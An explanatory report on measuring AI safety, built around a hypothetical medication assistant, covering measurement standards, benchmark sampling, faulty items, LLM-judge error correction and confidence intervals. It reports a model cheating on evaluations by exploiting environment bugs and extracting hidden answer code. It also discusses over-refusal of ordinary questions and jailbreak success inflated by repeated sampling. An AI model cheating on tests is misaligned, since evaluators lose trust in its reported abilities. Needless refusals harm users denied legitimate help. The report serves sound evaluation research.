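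A developer that tests its own model may collect, own and analyse the data, then decide on the model's release. A separate team within the company reduces this conflict of interest, but its members still share an employer and a launch date with the people whose work they test. An outside tester reduces it further but depends on the developer for access to the model and for assurance that the public will get the version it tested.

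An operator too small for either arrangement can still complete the sheet before the run, log every run including abandoned ones, and pay an outside pharmacist to relabel a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers. If it can hand over only one of ISO/IEC's roles, the best choice is probably the measurement reviewer, who checks that a measure suits its purpose. A faulty definition affects every later result, however carefully the collector works.

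### An early trial on a machine-learning model

In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) applied ISO/IEC 27004 to machine learning (this is Jan Schröder, not Katherine Schroeder of the NIST guide). They trained a neural network to recognise German road signs, attacked it under test conditions and followed the standard's steps from attributes towards a risk value. They hoped to combine the damage from the attack with the effort it required.

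They recorded effort as 21 steps, 1,037.23 seconds, 9% of the processor's capacity and 8,137.81 megabytes of graphics memory. They found no common scale for these, so they reported steps, time and computing resources separately, alongside a score for damage. Even the step count combines unlike things, because making a choice and training a whole model can each count as one step.

The damage score combines four common measures of a classifier. *Accuracy* is the share of all images that the network labels correctly. *Precision* is the share of images given a certain label that actually belong to that class, and *recall* is the share of images in that class that are given the label. The *F1 score* is a kind of average of precision and recall. All four run from 0 to 1, and a successful attack lowers them, so Schröder and Breier subtracted each from 1 and added up the results.

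| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack | 1 minus the value before | 1 minus the value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Average precision | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Average recall | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| F1 score | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Sum of the four | | | 0.22 | 3.89 |
| Published score | | | 0.1 | 4.62 |

The published scores do not match the sums. Four terms that are each at most 1 cannot add up to 4.62, and rounding would account for a difference of at most 0.02. A fifth term of 0.73 would explain the difference after the attack, but the paper describes no such term. It also could not explain the published score of 0.1 before the attack, because adding a term of zero or more would leave that total at 0.22 or higher. The calculation must therefore differ from the description in some other way or contain a mistake.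 The paper also says the dataset has 70 labels, but the network has 43 outputs, and this difference is not explained either.

Schröder and Breier call the risk "critical", the highest of three levels in a classification by ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications. They give no threshold that connects a score of 4.62 with that level, and acknowledge that they lack the comparable data needed to present the risk plausibly. In 15939's terms, they produced base measures and a derived measure but no indicator, because they had no decision criterion. They also reported figures for only one attack on one network, so the trial is weak evidence about how well the standard suits AI in general.

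The mismatch became visible only because they published the components as well as the total. A published formula should come with its terms, the range of each term and one worked example that readers can redo by hand. A familiar name is not enough, because people define the same name differently. Schroeder and colleagues, for example, define the false positive rate as the share of positive reports that are wrong, while statisticians usually define it as the share of truly negative cases that are reported as positive. Suppose the medication judge flags all 20 unsafe answers and 30 of the 980 safe ones. The false positive rate is then 60% (30/50) by Schroeder and colleagues' definition and about 3% (30/980) by the statisticians' definition.

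### What adding measures together does

Even with correct arithmetic, the damage score would have a problem. For any one label, precision *P* and recall *R* fix the F1 score completely:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Adding F1 to precision and recall therefore contributes almost no new information. It only gives the same failures more weight.

Overlap of this kind can reverse a ranking. Suppose assistant A gives a wrong dose in 3% of answers and never misses an emergency, while assistant B gets every dose right but misses an emergency in 4%. The sum of the two rates is 3 for A and 4 for B, so A looks safer. Adding a third rate, the share of answers that contain a wrong number, counts A's dose errors twice. A now scores 6 and B still scores 4, so B looks safer, though neither assistant has changed.

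Averaging overlapping measures reduces random error when they all target the same construct, but the benefit shrinks as their errors become more correlated. If two measures have the same error variance *s*² and their errors have correlation *r*, the error variance of their average is *s*²(1 + *r*)/2. Averaging therefore halves the error variance when the errors are independent, but reduces it by only 5% when their correlation is 0.9. Two judges built on the same language model may well be closer to the second case.

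Adding measures that have different units also causes trouble, because the choice of units can change which attack appears to need more effort. An attack that takes 1,037 seconds and 8,138 megabytes has a total of 9,175, while a hypothetical rival that takes 2,000 seconds and 7,500 megabytes has a total of 9,500, so the rival appears to need more effort. With time in minutes, the totals are about 8,155 and 7,533, and the first attack appears to need more. An analyst can remove the units by dividing each measure by its spread across many attacks, but an attack's score then changes whenever someone adds another attack to the comparison. Schröder and Breier could not calculate a spread because they had figures for only one attack.

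Multiplication avoids the problem with units, since a switch from seconds to minutes divides every score by 60 and preserves the order. But it fails on ratings, as averaging does. Ahmad, Sahib and Azuwa (2014), in *Effective Measurement Requirements for Network Security Management*, offer the formula "asset value × threat × vulnerability" as a metric of network risk. If the three factors are ratings from 1 to 5, a network rated 1, 5 and 5 scores 25, and one rated 2, 3 and 4 scores 24. If the analyst numbers the same grades from 0 to 4, the scores become 0 and 6, so the second network now ranks as riskier although neither network has changed.

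In the second volume of their guide, Schroeder and colleagues suggest that organisations may combine metrics or use scoring models to calculate risk, and call for consistent units and formats before aggregation. Consistent units prevent errors such as adding seconds to minutes, but not double counting or treating ratings as quantities. An operator who needs a composite indicator should publish its parts and weights, and check whether removing an overlapping part or rescaling another changes the ranking.

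### Leading, lagging and risk indicators

Schroeder and colleagues call a metric a *leading indicator* if it tracks events or behaviour that precede incidents, and a *lagging indicator* if it tracks outcomes. For the medication assistant, the number of injured users is a lagging indicator. The unsafe rate in a pre-release test is meant to be a leading indicator.

The injury count measures harm directly, but only after people have been hurt, and it may stay at zero for months because injuries are rare or nobody reports them. The unsafe rate can be measured early enough to prevent harm, but it is useful only if a higher rate goes with more injuries, which the operator has so far only assumed.

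The same metric can lead one event and lag another. Unsafe answers in the live assistant's logs come after the faulty update that caused them and before the injuries they may cause. An operator should therefore name the event an indicator is meant to precede.

A *key risk indicator* measures risk, whereas an effectiveness measure describes how well a control works, and one can improve while the other worsens. Suppose users ask the assistant 10,000 questions a day, 2% of its draft answers are dangerous, and a filter stops 90% of those. Of the 200 dangerous drafts, 20 reach users. A year later, users ask 50,000 questions a day, 2% of the drafts are still dangerous, and an improved filter stops 95% of those. Now 50 of the 1,000 dangerous drafts reach users. A report with only the filter's success rate would show an improvement, even though the public receives 2.5 times as many dangerous answers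 each day.

The operator can keep these measures apart only by recording where in the system the data come from. ISO/IEC warns organisations to check whether they obtained monitoring data before or after acting on the risk. Here, drafts collected before the filter show what the model tends to produce, answers collected after it show what users receive, and only comparing the two shows what the filter does.

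ISO/IEC itself does not always keep the categories separate. One of its example effectiveness measures covers known software weaknesses that an organisation has not yet repaired and how long they have been open. Its stated use is to determine the organisation's exposure to risk, which makes it a key risk indicator in NIST's terms, and a leading one. ISO/IEC's "performance measures" are close to what NIST calls implementation measures.

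### The record of quantified security

AI evaluators who borrow from information security should ask whether the metrics used there ever worked. A security metric can have a clear formula and a tidy chart even if no one has shown that organisations with better scores suffer fewer or less costly breaches. If security specialists seldom checked this, adopting their standards makes AI safety evaluation look more rigorous than the evidence supports.

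The guidance partly supports this objection. Schroeder and colleagues concede that security is difficult to measure perfectly because of a gap between mathematical models and practical implementations, citing a 2011 article by Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans. They recommend experimenting with relative metrics over time to find the best ones. Their section on developing, testing and validating measures deals mainly with whether a measure is relevant to the organisation's goals, and does not describe comparing scores with later incidents.

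Ahmad and colleagues derive eight criteria for an effective security metric from earlier publications. The criteria include being quantifiable, simple, comparable and aligned with business goals, but none requires evidence that the metric predicts attacks or losses. They planned to validate their own model by interviewing practitioners and comparing it with published metrics. These checks can catch omissions and confusing terms, but agreement with published metrics is little evidence that the model is valid if those metrics are poor.

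Breaches are also hard to use as a measure of security. They are rare for any one organisation, victims may hide them, and attackers change their methods once a defence works. A company without a breach last year may have been secure or just lucky. The rare and severe harms that worry AI safety researchers most are difficult to use as a measure in the same way. The medication test has less of this problem because pharmacists can read the answers and identify the dangerous ones.

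The standards bodies address validity to some extent in annexes. ISO/IEC/IEEE has an annex of example criteria for judging measurement results, including fitness for purpose, accuracy, repeatability and reproducibility. ISO/IEC (2019), a related standard on software quality, has an annex on the reliability of measurement and the validity of measures. These annexes can guide a check, but they cannot provide the missing evidence that a particular metric works.

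The objection is therefore strong against ready-made measures and risk scores. An AI evaluator should not assume that a metric is valid because it resembles an example in ISO/IEC 27004 or because its formula follows the steps of 15939. Those steps only turn the evaluator's belief about what matters into a result.

The case for the bookkeeping is much stronger. Defined counts, written formulas, criteria fixed beforehand, separate collectors and retained records are useful even without proof that a metric predicts harm, because nobody could find out whether it does without them. If the medication operator kept only monthly percentages from tests that changed over time, no later study could relate them to injuries. A complete sheet is still no evidence of safety, because a flawed metric can have one too.

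In their second volume, Schroeder and colleagues suggest that after a serious event, an organisation can look for existing measures that could have predicted it and for missing ones that would have made the risk easier to see. This is only the start of a test, because predictors are too easy to find in hindsight. Among forty measures, a few will have changed before almost any incident. The operator should write down beforehand which measures it expects to give warning, and count their false alarms.

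## Choosing test questions and scoring the answers

The documentation sheet lists the operator's data source as a harness log and a judge's output for 1,000 questions. The choice of questions and the judge's instructions can each shift the unsafe rate by several percentage points, even if the assistant doesn't change.

### Sampling the situations

The operator's written scope covers every question that adults might type about their own medicines, but nobody has a list of those questions to sample from. The operator can build a substitute by combining each of the most commonly taken medicines with each kind of question people ask (about doses, interactions, stopping, new symptoms) and each condition that changes the answer, such as pregnancy or kidney disease. Each combination is a situation that the test could include.

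Schroeder and colleagues describe three ways to draw a sample from a population. In *random sampling*, every member has the same chance of selection. This keeps the tester's preferences from biasing the sample, but the sample can easily miss rare situations. If 1% of the population are questions about lithium, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

*Stratified sampling* divides the population into groups and draws from each, so the operator can make sure the test includes emergencies. Schroeder and colleagues warn that it can bias results, which happens when the analyst ignores the groups' real sizes. Suppose 20 of the 100 situations are emergencies, and the judge flags 20 of the 200 answers to emergencies and 30 of the other 800. The unweighted rate of flagged answers is 5%. If only 2% of real questions concern emergencies, the rate weighted by real use is 0.02 × 10%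 + 0.98 × 3.75%, or about 3.9%. In real use, some topics can be far more common than others. Yu and colleagues report that in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, sexual content accounts for about 5.9% of queries and self-harm for 0.05%.

*Systematic sampling* takes members at a regular interval, such as every tenth entry in a log. It gives a biased sample when the list repeats a pattern at that interval. The medication test lists the ten wordings of each situation in the same order, so an operator who has a pharmacist check every tenth answer will only check answers to one kind of wording, perhaps the most formal.

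Benchmark builders seldom sample at random. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, while 39.3% relied at least partly on *convenience sampling*, which means using whatever data are at hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a good score does not predict how well a language model will handle larger numbers. Pharmacy exam questions would have a similar fault in the medication test, because they usually include every relevant fact about the patient.

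### Hand-written, generated and real questions

Most benchmarks take their questions from more than one source. In the same review, 43.3% of benchmarks included questions their builders wrote by hand, 42.6% reused questions from other benchmarks, and 31.2% included questions generated by a language model.

A pharmacist who writes a test question by hand knows the risks and can say what a good answer contains. But a pharmacist will mention a patient's kidney disease because it changes the dose, whereas a real user may leave it out or misspell the drug's name. A hand-written test can therefore show that the assistant uses such information well, even though users rarely provide it.

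Generated questions can cover thousands of combinations with little effort, but one mistake in the generator spreads through the whole set. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which introduces a detector of alignment failures and examines its errors on 24 benchmarks, documents several such mistakes. In each of three groups of items built from text games, between 54 and 65 items contained unfilled template variables, such as an instruction to keep the "`$player_dice_4$` name". Another set of 60 items contained only 12 distinct pairs of stories, each repeated five times with the same verdict. All 60 items had the same correct label, so a detector that gave that label to everything would have scored perfectly.

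Human review catches some of this. *ATBench* (2026) is a benchmark of recorded agent behaviour that software generated and filtered. Five members of the team that built it checked every item before release. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only five items, but among the items that stayed unsafe, they made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk or the type of harm. An operator who wants only an overall unsafe rate might need less checking than one who wants to know which kinds of failure to fix.

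Questions from real users have the right wording and occur with the right frequency. But dangerous questions are rare, logs contain private medical details, and before launch the operator has no users to collect questions from. The logs also won't show whether someone who asked about ibuprofen had a stomach ulcer, so nobody can be sure which answer would have been safe.

A mixture of sources makes sense for the medication test. Questions from an existing helpline could supply realistic wording and the weights for each type of situation, while pharmacists write the rare, dangerous cases. A language model could produce the ten wordings of each situation. Bean and colleagues would encourage this variation because small changes in phrasing are known to affect language models. The operator should report results for each source separately, since a large gap between the real and hand-written questions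 would suggest that one set misrepresents the danger.

### Longer conversations and needless refusals

The medication test consists of single questions, and extending it to conversations takes more than adding messages. If the user's messages are scripted in advance, the user can't respond to what the assistant says. A second language model can play the user and respond to the assistant, but it adds its own randomness and may not behave much like a patient. The operator also has to decide whether to count unsafe turns or unsafe conversations. If each turn independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, nearly 8% of eight-turn conversations will contain an unsafe turn.

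Judges may also do worse on conversations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge that checked agents handling multi-turn transactions in a live service. The judge caught about a fifth of the defect patterns, and it flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. This is one service and one kind of task, but when a judge reports no defects in a multi-turn test, the result needs a human check.

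The operator should also measure the *needless refusal rate*, the share of questions a competent pharmacist would answer that the assistant declines. The operator already counts refusals, but that count doesn't separate sensible refusals from those that left a user guessing about a missed dose. Suppose a new version cuts the unsafe rate from 5% to 1.5% but raises the needless refusal rate from 2% to 30%. Anyone who saw only the unsafe rate would approve the new version without knowing that it fails many more of the people it could have helped.

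Some safety tests score a model as safer for refusing ordinary questions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked through 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large study of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten prompts about political activities, they found that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

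### Faulty items

A benchmark can still contain many faulty items after experts have checked it repeatedly. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI published this set in August 2024 after three software engineers had independently reviewed each candidate problem to remove unfair ones.

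OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports a second review of the benchmark. The company selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description did not mention. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description had not asked for. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

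The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model often failed, so it is probably too high for the benchmark as a whole. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. That is still enough to matter. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. (Models had also seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores the other way.)

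OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a pipeline of AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. The engineers said the main fault was a test that let incomplete repairs pass in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. In a safety test, this is the more dangerous kind of fault because it hides failures.

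Safety benchmarks did worse than most in an audit by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, unsuitable software environments and unfair scoring. It classed a fault as major if it made the task unsolvable.

| Domain | Tasks inspected | Share with a major fault |
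|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medical | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| All nine domains | 34,285 | 25.7% |

About half of the faults in safety benchmarks were in scoring, which Wang and colleagues attribute to complex answers that need rubrics and automated judges. The auditing agent also makes mistakes. When they checked 56 of its major findings by hand, they confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least partly. Those findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks across the collection, so the agent's precision on safety tasks could be lower. Even so, the true share for safety would have to be far below 42% before anyone could reasonably use a safety benchmark without checking its items.

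*CourtGuard* (2026) addresses the same problem by checking existing labels. It used an AI system to find content labelled acceptable that seemed to violate safety policies from MLCommons or OpenAI, and changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with the system. It reports flip rates of 14.67% for BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat, two collections of labelled chatbot text. The auditors could see the system's reasoning. They also applied newer policies than the original labellers had used, so some flips reflect a change of definition. The search would also have missed acceptable content labelled harmful.

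Audits can go wrong in ways that their results don't reveal. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) records five kinds of failure that its authors met while checking safety benchmarks, including some they introduced while repairing others. It covers one pipeline, two models and 200 items, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

The medication operator can do a simpler check by having a pharmacist who did not write the questions read all 100 situations, say what a safe answer would have to contain, and mark any that lack the necessary facts. The operator should also recheck questions that every assistant fails, as in OpenAI's audit, and a sample of those that every assistant passes. An audit of failures alone will mostly find faults that make the assistant look worse than it is.

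### Rubrics and judges

A *rubric* is a set of written instructions for labeling answers. The operator's four-part definition of "unsafe" is the core of a rubric, but a usable rubric also includes worked examples, decisions on borderline cases and rules for unusual answers, such as one that gives a wrong dose and corrects it two sentences later.

The best early test of a rubric is to have two pharmacists apply it independently to the same answers. Their raw agreement will be misleadingly high if most answers are safe. Suppose each flags 10 of 200 answers, with 5 in common. They agree on 95% of all the answers but on only a third of the 15 that either of them flagged. *Cohen's kappa*, a common statistic that discounts agreement expected by chance, is about 0.47 here, where 1 is perfect agreement. The operator can rewrite the rubric if the pharmacists disagree because it is vague. A third pharmacist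 can settle disagreements about pharmacy itself, and the operator should report how often that happened.

A pharmacist would need days to read a thousand answers, so testers use language models to score them. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17.1% of the benchmarks used a model as a judge for at least part of the scoring, and 13.0% used human ratings. The accuracy of such judges depends so much on the task that general figures are of little help. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%.

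Some of the errors are systematic. Wang and colleagues cite research in which the length of an answer, its position and the order of the criteria in the rubric influenced the judge's verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues collect more examples from studies of jailbreaks. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful output. Models tend to favour their own output. One judge flagged responses containing only an end-of-text marker.

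An answer's tone may also affect its score. *Just Ask Jev* describes nine responses to harmful requests that the benchmark's own scorer rated harmful and the new detector did not. All nine opened with the villainous laugh of a persona that the attacker had told the model to adopt. After a manual check, the paper classed three as mere deflections and the other six as borderline. A judge for the medication test could make the opposite mistake and pass a dangerous dose because the answer sounds calm and professional.

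### Correcting the flagged rate

If the operator knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the total. Two numbers describe the judge. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of truly unsafe answers that it flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of truly safe answers that it leaves alone. Let *p* be the true unsafe rate and *q* the flagged rate. Flags come from unsafe answers that the judge catches and from safe answers that it wrongly flags, so on average:

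*q* = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp)

Multiplying out gives *q* = *p* × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both derive this formula for AI judges and trace it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

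Suppose the medication judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. If it flags 5% of answers, the corrected rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. The expected counts for this rate, rounded to whole answers, are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Truly safe | 29 | 945 | 974 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

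About 29 of the 50 flags are false. The judge is right about 97% of safe answers, but there are so many safe answers that the other 3% outnumber the unsafe answers it catches. Lee and colleagues point out that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. This judge overstates the unsafe rate when the true rate is below about 13% and understates it above that. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which flags are false, so an engineer who wants to fix the 21 real failures still has to read all 50 flagged answers.

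The result depends heavily on specificity, as the table shows for the same 50 flags.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 2.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 5.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 3.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.2% |

Changing the assumed specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 is enough to make an assistant that appeared perfect miss its target by a wide margin. The operator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that both pharmacists and the judge have labelled. When unsafe answers are rare, specificity matters more than sensitivity, so the pharmacists should spend most of their effort on safe answers. A random sample of 300 answers would contain only about eight unsafe ones, which is very few for estimating sensitivity. Adding more from the flagged answers would overstate sensitivity, because the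 judge has already caught every unsafe answer among them. Whether 2.6% differs from the 2% target depends on the uncertainty in the flagged rate, sensitivity and specificity.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews made similar points. On 164 pairs with human labels, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). The paper then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, setting the estimate to zero when the flagged rate was below 3.2%, because the formula gives a negative answer there. Both the specificity and this cut-off are based on just three errors among the 94 dissimilar pairs.

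The formula also fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* notes that in the batch with 23 confirmed defects, the correction could not recover any of them, because a flagged rate of zero can never yield a positive estimate.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the mix of answers changes between the calibration set and the test, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly right or wrong. An operator could then calibrate a judge once and use it on every new model. Fiedler tested whether this condition holds for two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions. He scored each judge by Se + Sp − 1, the denominator of the formula, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. A Gemma 4 judge scored 0.64 on one model's mathematics answers and 0.67 on the other's, but 0.18 and 0.53 on their biology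 answers. When a judge's errors differ between models like this, calibrating on one model and applying the result to both can reverse the comparison. In Fiedler's case study, using a shared calibration gave a confident result in favour of the worse model.

Fiedler's evidence is more relevant to an operator choosing between suppliers, because it shows the condition failing with real judges. The medication judge's figure of 0.77 is comfortable, but the operator should recheck it with fresh human labels for each new assistant. Fiedler also found that a different estimator, PPI++, performed better in his simulations. It bases its estimate on the human labels for the assistant under test and uses the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers only to refine that estimate.

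### Comparing attack success rates

When testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, the *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Developers use it to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are unsound because the rates may refer to different quantities, or may measure the same quantity badly.

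The number of attempts is the clearest example of the first problem. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*K*. This chance is 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

The last figure comes from a real comparison. An earlier study had reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established attack called GCG. For each prompt, Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses under various settings and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG sampled only one response. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

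They then sent 160 prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak and at a setting that made its responses highly random. They got at least one success on 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreaks in a published study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap means little, but much of the apparent success of jailbreaks may come from repeated attempts.

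The 63% figure also assumes that every prompt has the same 1% chance. If one prompt in 100 works every time and the others never do, 100 attempts per prompt still succeed on only 1% of prompts. Other mixtures with the same 1% average give results between 1% and 63%. A rate for single attempts therefore can't be converted into a rate for 100 attempts without results for each prompt. The measure's definition has to state the number of attempts and whether one success is enough, and the tester should keep every response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their code.

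Unequal judge error is an example of the second problem. In one of their illustrations, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet the measured success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76% of real successes and mislabels 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Equal accuracy is not enough for a fair comparison, so testers need to report the judge's two error rates separately for each system and, when comparing attacks, for each attack.

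### How the scoring rule can decide the result

A scoring rule can affect a result more than any error by the judge. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

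| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs of the same model produced estimates of which the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus.

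Counting cheating as failure measures how much work the model will complete within the rules, but it may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success mixes skill at the task with skill at cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

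The medication test involves the same choice when answers are incomplete. Suppose the harness cuts off 30 of the 1,000 answers mid-sentence, and none of them is among the 50 flagged answers. The flagged rate is 5% if the operator counts them as safe, 5.2% if it drops them and 8% if it counts them as unsafe. Dropping them could bias the rate, because long answers are the most likely to be cut off, and those may well concern the patients with the most complicated medicines. The operator should choose the rule before the run, and if another reasonable rule would change the decision, the head of clinical safety needs to see both results.

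## Calculating the uncertainty of a result

The medication operator has fixed the questions and the scoring rules, and the judge flags 50 of 1,000 answers. Another 1,000 questions written the same way would probably give a different count, and a second run of the same 1,000 might too. A *confidence interval* shows how large such differences could be. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The right width depends on what the operator means by the true value.

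### Which questions the result covers

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is a system's performance on the questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. The same distinction applies to an unsafe rate. The head of clinical safety needs the generalized rate, because members of the public will ask questions that are not among the operator's 1,000.

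*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes *prediction noise*, the variation in a model's answers to one question, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning the same questions measures prediction noise, and averaging the runs reduces it, but data noise stays the same.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates how much repeating questions helps in a hypothetical case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the estimated generalized score by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier scores. In one of his examples, doing so raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, so the test no longer measures the system people use.

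The usual margin of error is based on the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's summary of the report, this gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes uncertainty from sampling questions even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. It is valid for generalized accuracy, though more trials per question can narrow the interval. It also requires the questions to be independent, and those in the medication test are not. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a conclusion can depend on which one is measured.

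### The generalized linear mixed model

Keller and colleagues demonstrate an alternative called a *generalized linear mixed model*, or GLMM, which other sciences use for grouped data. A simple version for the medication test has three lines:

*y*ᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(*p*ᵢ)

logit(*p*ᵢ) = β + *u*ᵢ

*u*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

In the first line, *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the judge flags the answer to wording *j* of situation *i*, and 0 otherwise. Each situation has its own probability *p*ᵢ of a flag. The logit in the second line is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. β is the level common to all situations, and *u*ᵢ measures how much riskier or safer situation *i* is. The third line treats the 100 situations as a sample from a wider population whose risk varies with standard deviation σ, which lets the result extend to situations outside the test.

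Statisticians call this a random-intercept model. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes its use in defence testing, where it accounts for good and bad days and lets testers draw conclusions about days when they ran no tests.

Suppose the fitted values are β = −7.2 and σ = 4. A situation in the middle of the range then has a 0.07% chance of being flagged, while one two standard deviations riskier has a 69% chance. The average over all situations is 5%. An analyst who converted β alone into a percentage would report 0.07% and miss nearly all of the risk, which is concentrated in a few situations.

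Keller and colleagues fitted such models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but the intervals were narrower. The fitted models also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a set of language models scored about 83% on average. They answered the same question more consistently when the task was reading small tables than when it was judging logical validity, but their scores varied more between the table questions. In the medication test, this separation would help to distinguish gaps in knowledge from trouble with phrasing.

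The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell-shaped spread of *u*ᵢ. NIST says that a GLMM offers some ways to check these assumptions, but a test with few failures provides little evidence for doing so. None of NIST's three benchmarks measures safety, where failures are usually much rarer than wrong answers to hard exam questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends relying on a GLMM's point estimates only when the data are dense, and using Bayesian or nonparametric methods when they are sparse. It also found that ordinary linear models applied to pass/fail results attribute too much of the variation to random noise and too little to the tasks and models.

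### The margin in the medication test

If the 1,000 answers were independent, the 95% margin would be

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

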